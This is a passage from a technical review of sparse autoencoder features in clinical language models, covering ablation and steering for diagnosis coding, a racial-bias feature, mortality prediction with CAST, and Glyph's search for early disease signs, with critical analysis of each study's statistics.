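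*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words that its direction should make more likely. The input score measures how well these words match the text where the feature fires. The output score measures whether the model produces them when researchers strengthen the feature. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. These results come only from Gemma 2 models. An AUC for a diagnosis code depends only on where a feature fires, so it is probably a poor guide to how the feature affects the output.

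### Removing features from a coding system

Wu and colleagues tested ablation on their ICD-9 coding system. They used the system's label attention, which scores how relevant each token is to each code, to find the most relevant tokens in a note. They then removed the most relevant features of those tokens and measured the drop in the probability of the code that had been most probable, and the total change in the probabilities of all other codes. Removing a depression feature, for example, should lower the probabilities of codes for depressive disorders but not change that of postoperative wound infection. A high ratio of the first change to the second means that the removal was precise.

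| Removed from the highlighted tokens | Drop in top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 features | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 |
| SPINE features | 0.862 | 2.70 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.63 | 0.318 |
| The whole activation | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 |
| Single neurons | 0.575 | 2.11 | 0.273 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.90 | 0.002 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Wu and colleagues also tried independent component analysis, another standard decomposition, but removing its components had almost no effect.

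The drop in the top code is not enough on its own, because the random directions lowered it as much as the features did but also disrupted hundreds of other codes. Wu and colleagues call their figures softmax probabilities, but softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the other codes could never change by more than 2 in total. Either the system gives each code an independent probability, or the researchers added up the changes from several ablations.

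The features matter to the system's predictions, but removing them had nearly the same effect as deleting the highlighted tokens' activations. Removing the L1 features disturbed the other codes only about 3% less than deleting the activations did, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a feature is more specific to a code than the word it fires on.

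Most of the precision came from the label attention. When the researchers removed features from all tokens instead of only those it highlighted, the ratio fell from 0.326 to 0.005 for L1 and from 0.319 to 0.061 for SPINE.

In their first set of experiments, Wu and colleagues found that only about 500 features accounted for much of the ablation effect. If this held generally, clinicians could check much of what drives the predictions by reviewing a few hundred features. But the count comes from the faulty dictionaries trained mostly on padding, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat it for the new dictionaries.

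The same early experiments show how redundancy can hide a feature's role. Deleting all the highlighted tokens lowered the probability of the top code by 0.68, but deleting a random half lowered it by only 0.05. The remaining half evidently contained nearly all the information the system needed. A feature on just one of those tokens could therefore have seemed irrelevant in an ablation test.

Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the selected features of the highlighted tokens. The top code's probability fell by 0.143 with L1 features and by 0.462 with SPINE features. It did not fall when they substituted random vectors. They found this surprising and did not explain it. This result makes the ablation results harder to interpret, because a random replacement should also have removed the clinical information.

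### The features behind the word "and"

The example of "and", which the system highlighted for postoperative wound infection (998.59), is meant to show what features add to label attention. The published figure splits the highlighted words "and wound" into three features, which Wu and colleagues interpret as prepositions and conjunctions, removal of damaged tissue, and failure of wound healing.

The ablation results only partly support the wound-healing feature as the explanation for this code. The paper lists the eleven codes whose probability fell most when the researchers removed the feature, and 998.59 is not among them. Three are for surgical wounds that have come apart. Seven concern the chest, including repair of the chest wall, reopening of a recent chest incision and infection of the space between the lungs. Together, the eleven codes suggest a narrower concept than failure of wound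 healing, perhaps the breakdown of a breastbone wound after heart surgery.

Wu and colleagues also ran this test systematically, using the new dictionaries and 12,891 highlighted stop words (very common words such as "and" and "of"). They counted an explanation as correct if the highlighted code was among the ten codes that any of the word's strongly active features affected most. The explanations were correct for 91% of the words with L1 features, 89% with SPINE features, 61% with neurons and 37% with random directions. By this standard, the wound-healing feature alone would not explain code 998.59, but the feature for removing damaged tissue might.

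The test also favours the larger dictionaries. Up to 215 autoencoder features can count as strongly active for one word, and with ten codes each they can supply up to 2,150 guesses. About 27 of the model's 768 neurons count as strongly active, so they supply at most 270. With up to 2,150 guesses among roughly 3,700 codes, the autoencoder could find many correct codes by chance. A fairer test would allow every method the same number of guesses.

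In a steering test, Wu and colleagues gave the system only padding and set one feature at a time to an activation of 50. They then counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. L1 features raised 3,449 codes by that much, while SPINE features and random directions each raised 3,681, so the number of codes is not evidence that the features are meaningful. An activation of 50 is also extreme, because the strongest activations in the paper's printed examples are below 0.5.

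The researchers then repeated the stop-word test, using the codes that each feature had raised. The test again found 89% of the highlighted codes with SPINE, but only 55% with L1 and 26% with random directions. At least for SPINE, strengthening a feature raised codes related to the ones that fell when it was removed. Only 928 L1 features and 1,353 SPINE features could raise any code by 0.5, which suggests to the researchers that features represent broader concepts than individual codes.

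### Steering towards the right chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered models with directions for whole ICD-9 chapters instead of single features. They gave each model a discharge summary and a list of 17 chapters, lettered A to Q, and asked for the letter of the principal diagnosis. They added the direction of the note's true chapter at the last token before the answer. They tried every layer with five positive and five negative strengths, picked the best combination of layer and strength on half of the notes, and measured its effect on the other half.

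They planned four controls, each of which changes one part of the experiment:

| Control | Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Build the direction from arbitrary groups of notes | The procedure finds a helpful direction for any grouping |
| Wrong chapter | Add another chapter's direction | Any push towards medical content helps |
| Random direction | Add a random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of this size helps |
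| Answer letter | Add the direction that directly raises the correct letter's score | The chapter direction is the letter in disguise |

For this task, the paper gives figures only for the last two. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the cosine similarity between the chapter directions and the letter directions was about 0.003, and adding the letter direction did not reproduce the gain. The table shows the gains from the chapter direction before and after subtracting the average effect of random directions.

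| Model | Normal probability of correct letter | Gain | Gain minus random effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.465 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | 0.069 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.443 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
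| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | 0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 0.321 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 0.496 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

The five Qwen models gained 0.04–0.08, and their confidence intervals exclude zero. The gains in several Gemma models are close to zero, and for both Gemma-3-27B models the interval includes zero.

The last column can make a small gain look large. In Gemma-3-4B-pt, the chapter direction raised the probability by 0.006 and the random directions lowered it by 0.035, so the column shows a difference of 0.041, most of which comes from the drop caused by the random directions.

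The researchers conclude that the models use these directions in their decisions. In support of this, adding the directions with negative strength lowered the probability of the correct letter. But the researchers chose each direction by looking up the note's correct chapter, so the injection works like a hint. The gains show that later layers can use the hint, but not that they rely on the same direction without the injection. Testing that would require removing the direction from unsteered models, and the researchers report no such results. Even with the hint, Qwen3-8B-Base gave the correct letter a probability of only about 0.44.

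The controls also cannot show whether the direction represents disease or a ward's template, because wrong-chapter and random directions would fail in either case.

II-Medical-8B answers about 98% of notes with the same letter, although its activations separate the chapters well. In a separate analysis, adding the right direction raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. The researchers describe the effect as roughly 35 times that of random directions, but their figures of 0.057 and 0.016 give a factor of about 3.6.

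### Readable layers and steerable layers

The best single features separate the chapters about equally well at almost every depth, but steering works much better in some layers than in others. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference in effect between the weakest and strongest injections was 0.283 in the most responsive layers but only 0.022 in other layers with nearly the same AUC. A researcher who picks a layer by AUC alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

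Vaidyanathan and colleagues also write that in the Qwen models, the best layer for steering is never the layer with the highest AUC. But an appendix gives layer 23 of Qwen3-8B-Base and layer 24 of II-Medical-8B as the "selected peak layer" for AUC, and steering worked best in those same layers. "Selected peak layer" may refer to the peak for steering. AUC is so similar across layers that its exact peak matters little anyway, and the difference between 0.283 and 0.022 is better evidence of a mismatch.

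In the Qwen models, the best layers for steering were about 60–85% of the way through the network. The researchers suggest that steering works best where the model turns its internal computation into an answer. The Gemma results don't fit this explanation, because Gemma's best layers were between 2 and 11, in the first quarter of the network.

The choice of strengths may explain why pushes worked best in early layers and why the gains in Gemma were small. For all six Gemma models, the best strength was 100, the highest tested, so a stronger push might have worked better. Gemma's activations are also much larger than Qwen's. At the layers used for the free-text experiment, the typical difference between chapters had a length of 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A push of 100 is 15% of that difference in the Gemma model, while a push of 30 is 166% of it in the Qwen model. Activations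 also grow with depth, so the same push is relatively stronger in early layers. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence that the chapter directions have no effect on Gemma models.

### Diagnoses in free text

In the free-text experiment, three models wrote their own diagnosis for each of 1,624 notes while the researchers added the direction for the note's true chapter at every generated token. This time the researchers scaled the strength to each model's activations. An answer counted as correct if it matched that chapter.

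The researchers report the net gain and the number of answers that changed. If every change was between right and wrong, which fits their *p* values, the results break down as follows:

| Model | Net gain per 100 notes | Became right | Became wrong | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 46 | 28 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 87 | 49 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 1.2 | 69 | 49 | 0.080 |

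Gemma-3-4B-it gained about as much as Qwen3-8B-Base, which supports the idea that the strengths used earlier were too low for Gemma. Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the answers worse. The researchers combine the three tests into *p* = 0.00046, but their method assumes the results are independent. If all three models received the same notes, the combined evidence is somewhat weaker.

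The gains are in naming the right chapter, which is a coding task, though the researchers describe them as additional correct diagnoses. Suppose a patient has heart failure and steering changes the model's answer from "pneumonia" to "heart attack". The new answer counts as correct because both heart conditions are in the circulatory chapter, yet it could lead to the wrong treatment. If the coder chose the wrong chapter, steering towards it also counts as an improvement. The summaries also include the discharge diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't test whether steering would help a physician who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

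In practice, nobody would know the true chapter in advance. The researchers propose using the department or the physician's specialty as a guide. But a cardiology patient may turn out to have pneumonia, and steering would then push the model towards the wrong chapter. The researchers do not test how much of the gain would remain if the department determined the steering direction.

### A feature for race

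Steering can also reveal associations that a model should not use. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features that predict whether a patient is Black or white. They used public dictionaries for the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They took each feature's highest activation in a summary and trained a classifier on these values.

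In both models, the most predictive feature fired on the term "African-American". It alone reached an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the notes mention race. It also fired on conditions that are relatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and an altercation with the police.

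Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models processed short accounts of 500 hospital stays. They asked each model to state the patient's race and to decide whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Their steering formula raises the feature's activation in proportion to the strongest feature in the input:

*f′* = *f* + α*f*ₘₐₓ

The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, so a clinician could not have detected its influence from reading them.

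The experiment shows that the feature strongly affects the answer. It doesn't isolate the effect of race, although Ahsan and Wallace describe it as changing only the patient's race. The feature also fires on mentions of violence and prison, so strengthening it may make the model treat the patient as violent as well as Black.

The comparison with white patients is also imperfect because the researchers found no suitable feature in the middle layers and used one from a later layer. They also chose α by looking for many "yes" answers in fluent text, so the increases are close to the largest they could produce rather than typical.

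Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. For each condition, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models 500 times to invent a patient who had it, and counted how often the patient was Black.

| Condition | Normally | With a prompt against stereotypes | After removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

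The intervention mostly failed on more realistic tasks. The researchers added either "African-American" or "white" to real hospital notes and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used written cases in which the model had to decide whether to offer pain medication. They measured the log odds of "yes" against "no" and compared the two versions of each case.

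The difference was statistically significant in all five combinations of task and model, though not always in the same direction. It was largest for fibroids, at 0.51, so the odds of "yes" were typically about 1.7 times as high for the African-American version. Removing all nine race-related features found in that model reduced the difference by only 0.05. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, removing seven such features from the smaller model reduced it by 0.03. Removing race-related features had no effect in the other three combinations, and removing them from five layers at once did not noticeably improve the results. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five combinations, but overcorrected on the cocaine abuse task.

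Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing enough features to eliminate the bias could also remove information the model needs for the patient's care. Part of the effect may also come from what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which no list of race features would include. Both models are old and small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

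### Whether simpler directions steer as well

A researcher can steer a model without a sparse autoencoder by using the difference between the average activation of notes inside a chapter of diagnosis codes and the average of notes outside it. *AxBench* (2025), a general steering benchmark, reports that simple baselines, including prompting and this difference between averages, outperform sparse autoencoders. If that result held for clinical notes, the sparse autoencoder would be unnecessary for steering.

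Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two kinds of direction on three models. The table shows the best change in the probability of the correct letter across the strengths they report for both kinds.

| Model | Difference between averages | Chapter direction from the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.003 | +0.038 |
| II-Medical-8B | +0.049 | +0.073 |
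| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | −0.029 | +0.009 |

They suggest that the autoencoder keeps the parts of the direction that later layers use and drops parts that only correlate with the chapter. This is possible, but they do not test it. Since a perfect reconstruction would make the two directions identical, the advantage must come from what the dictionary leaves out. The cosine between the two directions would show how much it leaves out, but they do not report it.

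The comparison may also favour the autoencoder. The researchers used one selected layer per model, and if they selected it with the autoencoder's direction, the simpler direction might work better at another layer. All three models are from the Qwen family, and the task is choosing a letter. *AxBench* covers general concepts, and under one of its prompts the response must include a given concept even if that makes it less coherent. Its comparison is broader, so it is the better guide to steering in general, but the clinical result is a reason to test both directions on notes.

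How researchers choose the features may also explain part of the disagreement. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name the features, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The chapter directions also rely on labels and combine many features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing features only by how strongly they were associated with a behaviour did not give the best steering. The feature with the highest AUC for a diagnosis code may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

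Prompting is a strong alternative to steering on the clinical task too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues told models that they were specialists in the note's true chapter, accuracy at choosing the letter rose by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points across the ten models reported. Assigning another specialty changed accuracy little. They did not try the same prompts in the free-text experiment, where steering gained 1.1 to 2.3 points, so it is unclear whether steering offers anything beyond a one-sentence prompt.

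In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of clinical triage, a model's activations distinguished dangerous cases from safe ones almost perfectly, but its answers were more than 50 percentage points worse. Steering with 3,695 autoencoder features corrected none of the dangerous cases the model had missed (confidence interval 0–4.6%). The best of the four methods tested used a direction trained to separate truthful from untruthful output, and it corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed cases.

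## Predictions and discoveries about patients

To support a claim about patients, researchers need an outcome from outside the note, such as a death or a disease that appears years later. A feature can match a diagnosis code and change a model's answer without predicting what will happen to the patient. Mu and Chen's CAST uses discharge summaries to predict deaths. Glyph, by Holland and colleagues, searches scans, radiology reports and blood tests for early signs of disease.

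### Predicting death after discharge

Mu and Chen tested CAST on 49,832 discharge summaries from 39,705 MIMIC-IV patients. In about 1,830 cases (3.7%), the patient died within 30 days of leaving hospital. The death records come from an external registry, so this outcome does not depend on hospital coders. The dataset excludes patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice.

CAST freezes the language model up to the dictionary's layer. At that layer, it subtracts every feature that the labelling model consistently classified as an artifact, then trains the layers above to predict death. Mu and Chen compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the same upper layers without subtracting anything. They also tried deleting the artifacts from the text before fine-tuning. The table shows the AUC of each method.

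| Language model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

The largest gain in AUC was 0.026, for ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Deleting the artifacts from the text was enough to gain 0.023, and the remaining 0.003 is well within the margin of error. Deleting text lowered the AUC in the other three settings, so it is not a dependable substitute. CAST did not help Clinical-Longformer at layer 8 with either design.

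The baseline at layer 11 is also weak, because only the last of the model's 12 layers was fine-tuned. When Mu and Chen applied ordinary fine-tuning to every layer above the fourth, ClinicalBERT reached 0.842. At each method's best layer, CAST leads ordinary fine-tuning by 0.858 to 0.842 for ClinicalBERT and by 0.874 to 0.867 for Clinical-Longformer.

The test set has 7,568 notes and only about 270 deaths. CAST's gain in AUC was statistically significant in four of the eight comparisons in the table. Mu and Chen also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity and is more informative when an outcome is rare. None of the eight gains on that measure was significant. All the runs used the same random seed, so the significance tests account for random variation in the choice of test patients but not in training.

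Mu and Chen report that CAST improves calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better. CAST scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in most settings, and its best score was 0.051. But predicting the average risk of 3.6% for every patient would score 0.036 × 0.964 = 0.035, which is better than every model they report.

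The likely reason is that training weighted each death about 26 times as heavily as each survival, which raises all the predicted risks. Researchers could correct the risks after training without changing the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Without that correction, a clinician should not take a predicted risk of 20% to mean that one in five such patients will die.

Even the ranking has limited practical use. CAST's F1 for ClinicalBERT at layer 11 was 0.30, which could mean that the model identifies 30% of the deaths and 30% of its warnings are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, reached 0.32 without any training on the task. No version of CAST beat that at the standard threshold, although one reached 0.34 after the researchers tuned it. Mu and Chen call CAST a research framework, not a clinical tool.

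Mu and Chen repeated the test on 42,548 summaries from MIMIC-III. The TopK version again had a higher AUC than ordinary fine-tuning in three settings and a lower one for Clinical-Longformer at layer 8. But MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV, so CAST still needs to be tested at another hospital. The two datasets also share some patients, and Mu and Chen do not mention removing them, so the test may include people whose notes the model had already trained on.

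### Which features raise the predicted risk

CAST also estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. For feature *j*, the contribution is

*Aⱼ* = Σₜ *fⱼₜ* (*gₜ* · *dⱼ*)

Here *fⱼₜ* is how strongly the feature fires on token *t*, and *dⱼ* is the feature's direction. The gradient *gₜ* measures how quickly the model's score for death changes as the token's activation changes. The score is the log odds of death, so a contribution of 0.1 raises the odds by about 10%.

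In the earlier toy example, the kidney injury feature fired at 2.02 with direction (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose the gradient is (−0.1, 0.2). The dot product of the gradient and the direction is 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22, so the contribution is 2.02 × 0.22 = 0.44. The feature multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.6.

This approximates the effect of ablating the feature. It needs only one forward and one backward pass for all the features, while real ablation needs a separate pass for each. Mu and Chen checked it against real ablation on 30 notes. The two methods ranked the features almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.976, but the estimated effect sizes were off by 38% on average. The method is therefore better for finding the most influential features than for measuring their influence.

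Mu and Chen then averaged each feature's contribution over the test notes in which it was active. The table shows some of the results for layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, from all three dictionary designs.

| Feature | Average contribution | In the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | +0.21 | No |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | Yes |
| Worsening or new symptoms | +0.15 | Yes, as "COPD exacerbation" |
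| Anxiety | +0.13 | No |
| Lung disease, particularly cancer | +0.12 | No |
| Improvement in the patient's condition | +0.09 | No |
| Metastatic disease | +0.04 | Yes |
| Acute kidney failure | +0.02 | Yes |
| Mentions of discharge | −0.18 | Yes |
| Walking independently | −0.29 | Yes |

Mu and Chen describe the features that raise the predicted risk of death as clinically plausible. This description fits the four they name in the main text. In their appendix, however, the feature with the largest positive contribution is for a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding, and a feature for patients getting better also raises the predicted risk. The main text omits both, along with anxiety and lung disease, but includes metastatic disease and kidney failure, which contribute less. A clinician who read only the main text would trust the model more than the full list justifies.

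The soft abdomen feature may reflect which patients get a detailed abdominal examination, or it may partly cancel out another feature, but nobody has checked either explanation. An audit should find oddities like this, so the attribution method seems useful, provided researchers report everything they find with it.

The "mentions of discharge" feature still affects predictions because the three labelling runs did not all mark it for suppression. Another feature, for major surgery, lowers the risk by 0.12, and its example passage is just the section heading "major surgical or invasive procedure". The walking features are harder to classify. Three of them have the same example passage, "activity status: ambulatory - independent", which looks like a standard field in the discharge form. The wording is a template, but a physician chose the entry and it describes the patient, so suppressing every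 feature that responds to templates would remove clinical information. Mu and Chen acknowledge this and recommend that experts review the list of suppressed features.

They also compared blocking artifact features with blocking an equal number of mortality-related features. Blocking artifact features improved the predictions, and blocking mortality-related ones made them worse. This supports the labels, but the two sets may not carry equal amounts of information, and they did not block a random set for comparison.

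### Why a predictor is not a cause

Palliative care raises the predicted risk because physicians offer it to patients who are already seriously ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have advanced cancer. Of these, 80 receive palliative care, as do 20 of the other 900, and the care has no effect on survival. Within 30 days, 30% of the patients with advanced cancer die, compared with 2% of the others.

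| | Patients | Expected deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 100 | 80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.02 = 24.4 | 24.4% |
| No palliative care | 900 | 20 × 0.30 + 880 × 0.02 = 23.6 | 2.6% |

The risk is about nine times as high for patients receiving palliative care, but the care doesn't cause the increase. The cancer is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the predictor and the outcome. A model that uses this feature predicts well, but withdrawing palliative care would save no lives. Similarly, patients who can walk unaided are usually healthier, so typing "ambulatory - independent" into a note would lower the predicted risk without making the patient healthier.

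A feature can cause a model's prediction without causing the outcome it predicts. If researchers remove a palliative care feature and the predicted risk of death falls, they have shown that the feature affects the prediction. The experiment changes nothing about the patient, so it cannot show what causes death.

Sainsbury and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of cause using a drug effect that physicians already understand. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Their model generates sequences of future clinical events, in which the INR tended to rise after warfarin. They weakened or removed the features for a high INR and measured whether this rise became smaller. In three of four experiments, the change was larger than the average change from random features, but it did not clearly fall outside the range for random features in any of them. Since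 they could not tie even a known drug effect to particular features, linking a feature to an unknown effect would need much stronger evidence.

### Whether features predict better than simpler inputs

Mu and Chen cite Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Sparse autoencoder features for classifications and transferability*, as showing that features can be effective inputs for a classifier and transfer between models. Mu and Chen adapted that method as a baseline. They kept the language model and dictionary frozen, added up each feature's activation over the whole note and trained a linear classifier on the totals. This classifier had a lower AUC than ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve settings (two language models, two layers and three dictionary designs).

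That comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning also adapts the language model to the task. Another of their baselines, Self-Regul, is closer to the feature classifier. They implemented it as a linear classifier on the frozen model's average activations, with the artifact features subtracted. Its AUC was 0.835–0.851 across settings, compared with 0.667–0.827 for the feature classifier.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers fitted the feature classifier. They fitted at least 8,192 weights to data with fewer than 1,600 deaths. Adding up activations also makes long notes look different from short ones, whatever their content. For Clinical-Longformer at layer 11, the AUC was 0.815 with the TopK dictionary but only 0.667 with BatchTopK, and two dictionaries for the same layer are unlikely to differ that much in the information they contain.

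The mathematics also suggests that features should not do much worse than the full activations. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum *w* · *x*. If the dictionary reconstructs *x* well, then

*w* · *x* ≈ *w* · (*D f* + *b*) = (*Dᵀw*) · *f* + *w* · *b*

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the features, with weights *Dᵀw*. Any linear classifier on the activations therefore has a near-equivalent on the features, even when both are averaged over a note. If a classifier on the features does much worse, either the dictionary has lost information needed for the prediction or there are too few patients to learn the larger number of weights. A classifier on the features can also do better, because ReLU and TopK are not linear and may isolate a signal that a weighted sum of *x* would mix with others.

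Sainsbury and colleagues used complete records in INSPECT, the outpatient dataset, to predict how long patients stay. The full activations explained 0.67 of the variation (R²), while the features explained 0.13 with 16 active at a time and 0.07 with 64. With 128 active, R² fell to −0.15, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. But when the features were used to predict death, also from complete records, the AUC rose from 0.929 with 16 active to 0.960 with 128. The researchers conclude that features suit events such as death, whereas full activations suit quantities such as length of stay.

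Overfitting is at least as likely for length of stay. Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction, so by the equation above a linear model should have more information to use. A falling R² suggests that it also fits more noise. The advantage for predicting death with complete records disappeared when the researchers limited the input, as it did in the 48-hour intensive-care results described earlier. With one year of INSPECT records and deaths counted over three years, the features had an AUC of 0.697, compared with 0.800 for the full activations and 0.785 for simple token counts. There were only 41 deaths, so these figures are imprecise.

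In these clinical tests, features did not reliably predict better than the activations they came from. The loss in performance from using them ranged from almost nothing in one intensive-care dataset to about 0.10 in AUC on INSPECT. The better argument for features is that people can inspect them, but this depends on the labels being right.

### Searching for early signs of disease

Features could also point researchers to signs of disease that nobody has thought to look for. In Glyph, Holland and colleagues used 20,391 abdominal CT examinations from 14,652 patients at Stanford. They used one existing model to turn each scan into a vector, another for the radiologist's report, and a model they built themselves for the blood tests. They then trained a dictionary for each of the three and obtained 4,285 features, including 3,315 from the reports.

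They then tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that first appeared in a patient's codes one to four years after the scan, for a total of 604,185 tests. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, about 30,000 of these would look significant by chance alone, so they divided 0.05 by the number of tests and required *p* ≤ 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. They also kept only features linked to a higher risk, which left 4,463 associations involving 397 features.

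Holland and colleagues fixed this list and checked it in three other groups of patients without retraining anything.

| Group | Patients | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, held-out patients | 3,667 | 69.3% |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic (scans and reports only) | 6,085 | 54.7% |

Physicians already knew many of the associations. For example, a report feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) predicted liver cancer in all four groups. A rise of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds of liver cancer by 2.45 at Stanford and by 1.64 at the Mayo Clinic. These rediscoveries suggest the method can find real signs of disease.

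The replication rates are impressive, but the reported *p* values are somewhat too small because the researchers treated every scan as independent, although many patients had more than one. The Mayo Clinic's 14,199 scans came from 6,085 patients, or about 2.3 each, and repeated scans of one person add less information than scans of different people.

Associations with text features can also fail to replicate at other hospitals. The report feature for metastatic cancer had 32 associations at Stanford, of which 26 replicated at the community hospital and none at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues suspect that differences in coding explain this. The dictionary for reports also reconstructed the Mayo data less well than the Stanford data, so the Mayo radiologists may word their reports differently. Discharge summaries vary between hospitals at least as much as radiology reports do, so features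 from notes are likely to have similar problems.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary diagnosis codes would have produced the same discoveries. They grouped each patient's past codes into phecodes and ran the same search. The codes yielded 15,274 associations, over three times as many as Glyph, but only 49.1% replicated in the held-out Stanford patients and 63.9% at the community hospital. This comparison favours Glyph, because the 141 diagnoses were among those that its underlying models predicted best. The two approaches are complementary, because the codes cover the patient's whole medical history, while Glyph uses only one scan, its report and recent blood tests.

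The researchers also tested whether Glyph features improved predictions based on published risk markers. An AI agent screened 342,647 papers on 21 diseases, and the researchers rebuilt 411 of the markers from their own data. Predictions from these markers had an average AUC of 0.749 in new patients, and adding ten Glyph features per disease raised it to 0.774. For sepsis it rose from 0.673 to 0.706, but for dementia it did not improve. The features evidently add some information to the markers. This does not establish that the associations are new, because the 411 markers came from only 293 selected studies, and physicians may know of others.

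### Removing the effect of other illnesses

Replication does not rule out confounding, because sick patients resemble each other in every hospital. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and alcohol, and for up to ten other features that predicted the same disease. Their method estimates how much of the feature and of the disease these factors can explain, then tests whether the unexplained parts are still associated. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) survived this adjustment at Stanford. A feature for fluid in the abdomen, which many serious illnesses cause, lost 54 of its 68 associations.

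A simple adjustment can remove an association between a feature and a disease. In one demonstration, a user asked an AI agent connected to Glyph for the ten main causes of a heart attack, and the agent returned a table of predictors. One was a feature for anaemia with low albumin, a blood protein. Each standard deviation increase in this feature was associated with 1.46 times the odds of a heart attack, but the odds ratio was 1.00 after adjustment for age, sex, smoking, alcohol and weight. Those five factors could therefore explain the whole association. A less careful reader could easily have mistaken the unadjusted list for a list of causes.

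The adjustment can also miss the most important confounder. The researchers did not adjust for any feature whose correlation with the tested feature was 0.35 or higher, to avoid adjusting for the same finding twice or for a consequence of it. For an enlarged spleen, this rule left liver disease out of the adjustment, even though cirrhosis can cause both an enlarged spleen and liver cancer. Under this rule, the association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer held in all four groups of patients. The association weakened when the researchers deliberately adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings. They chose the 0.35 cut-off by inspection and acknowledge that the results are sensitive to it.

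An image feature that Holland and colleagues call I87 predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. It often occurs in patients whose gallbladder has been removed, but this doesn't explain its predictions. The researchers covered parts of 15 scans to find out which regions the feature depends on, and the effect was concentrated around the spleen, liver, duodenum and nearby veins. They don't know what the feature represents, but they suggest that the image model may have learned a sign that doctors don't yet recognise.

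### What would turn a candidate into a finding

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* also reports groupings in hospital records that differ from those of the ICD, including single features that may match known syndromes. But an unfamiliar grouping may reflect hospital practice rather than disease. One feature that Sainsbury and colleagues found combines a benzodiazepine, an opioid and propofol, the drugs that keep patients sedated on a ventilator. The pattern is consistent and corresponds to no diagnosis code, but it describes a treatment routine rather than a syndrome.

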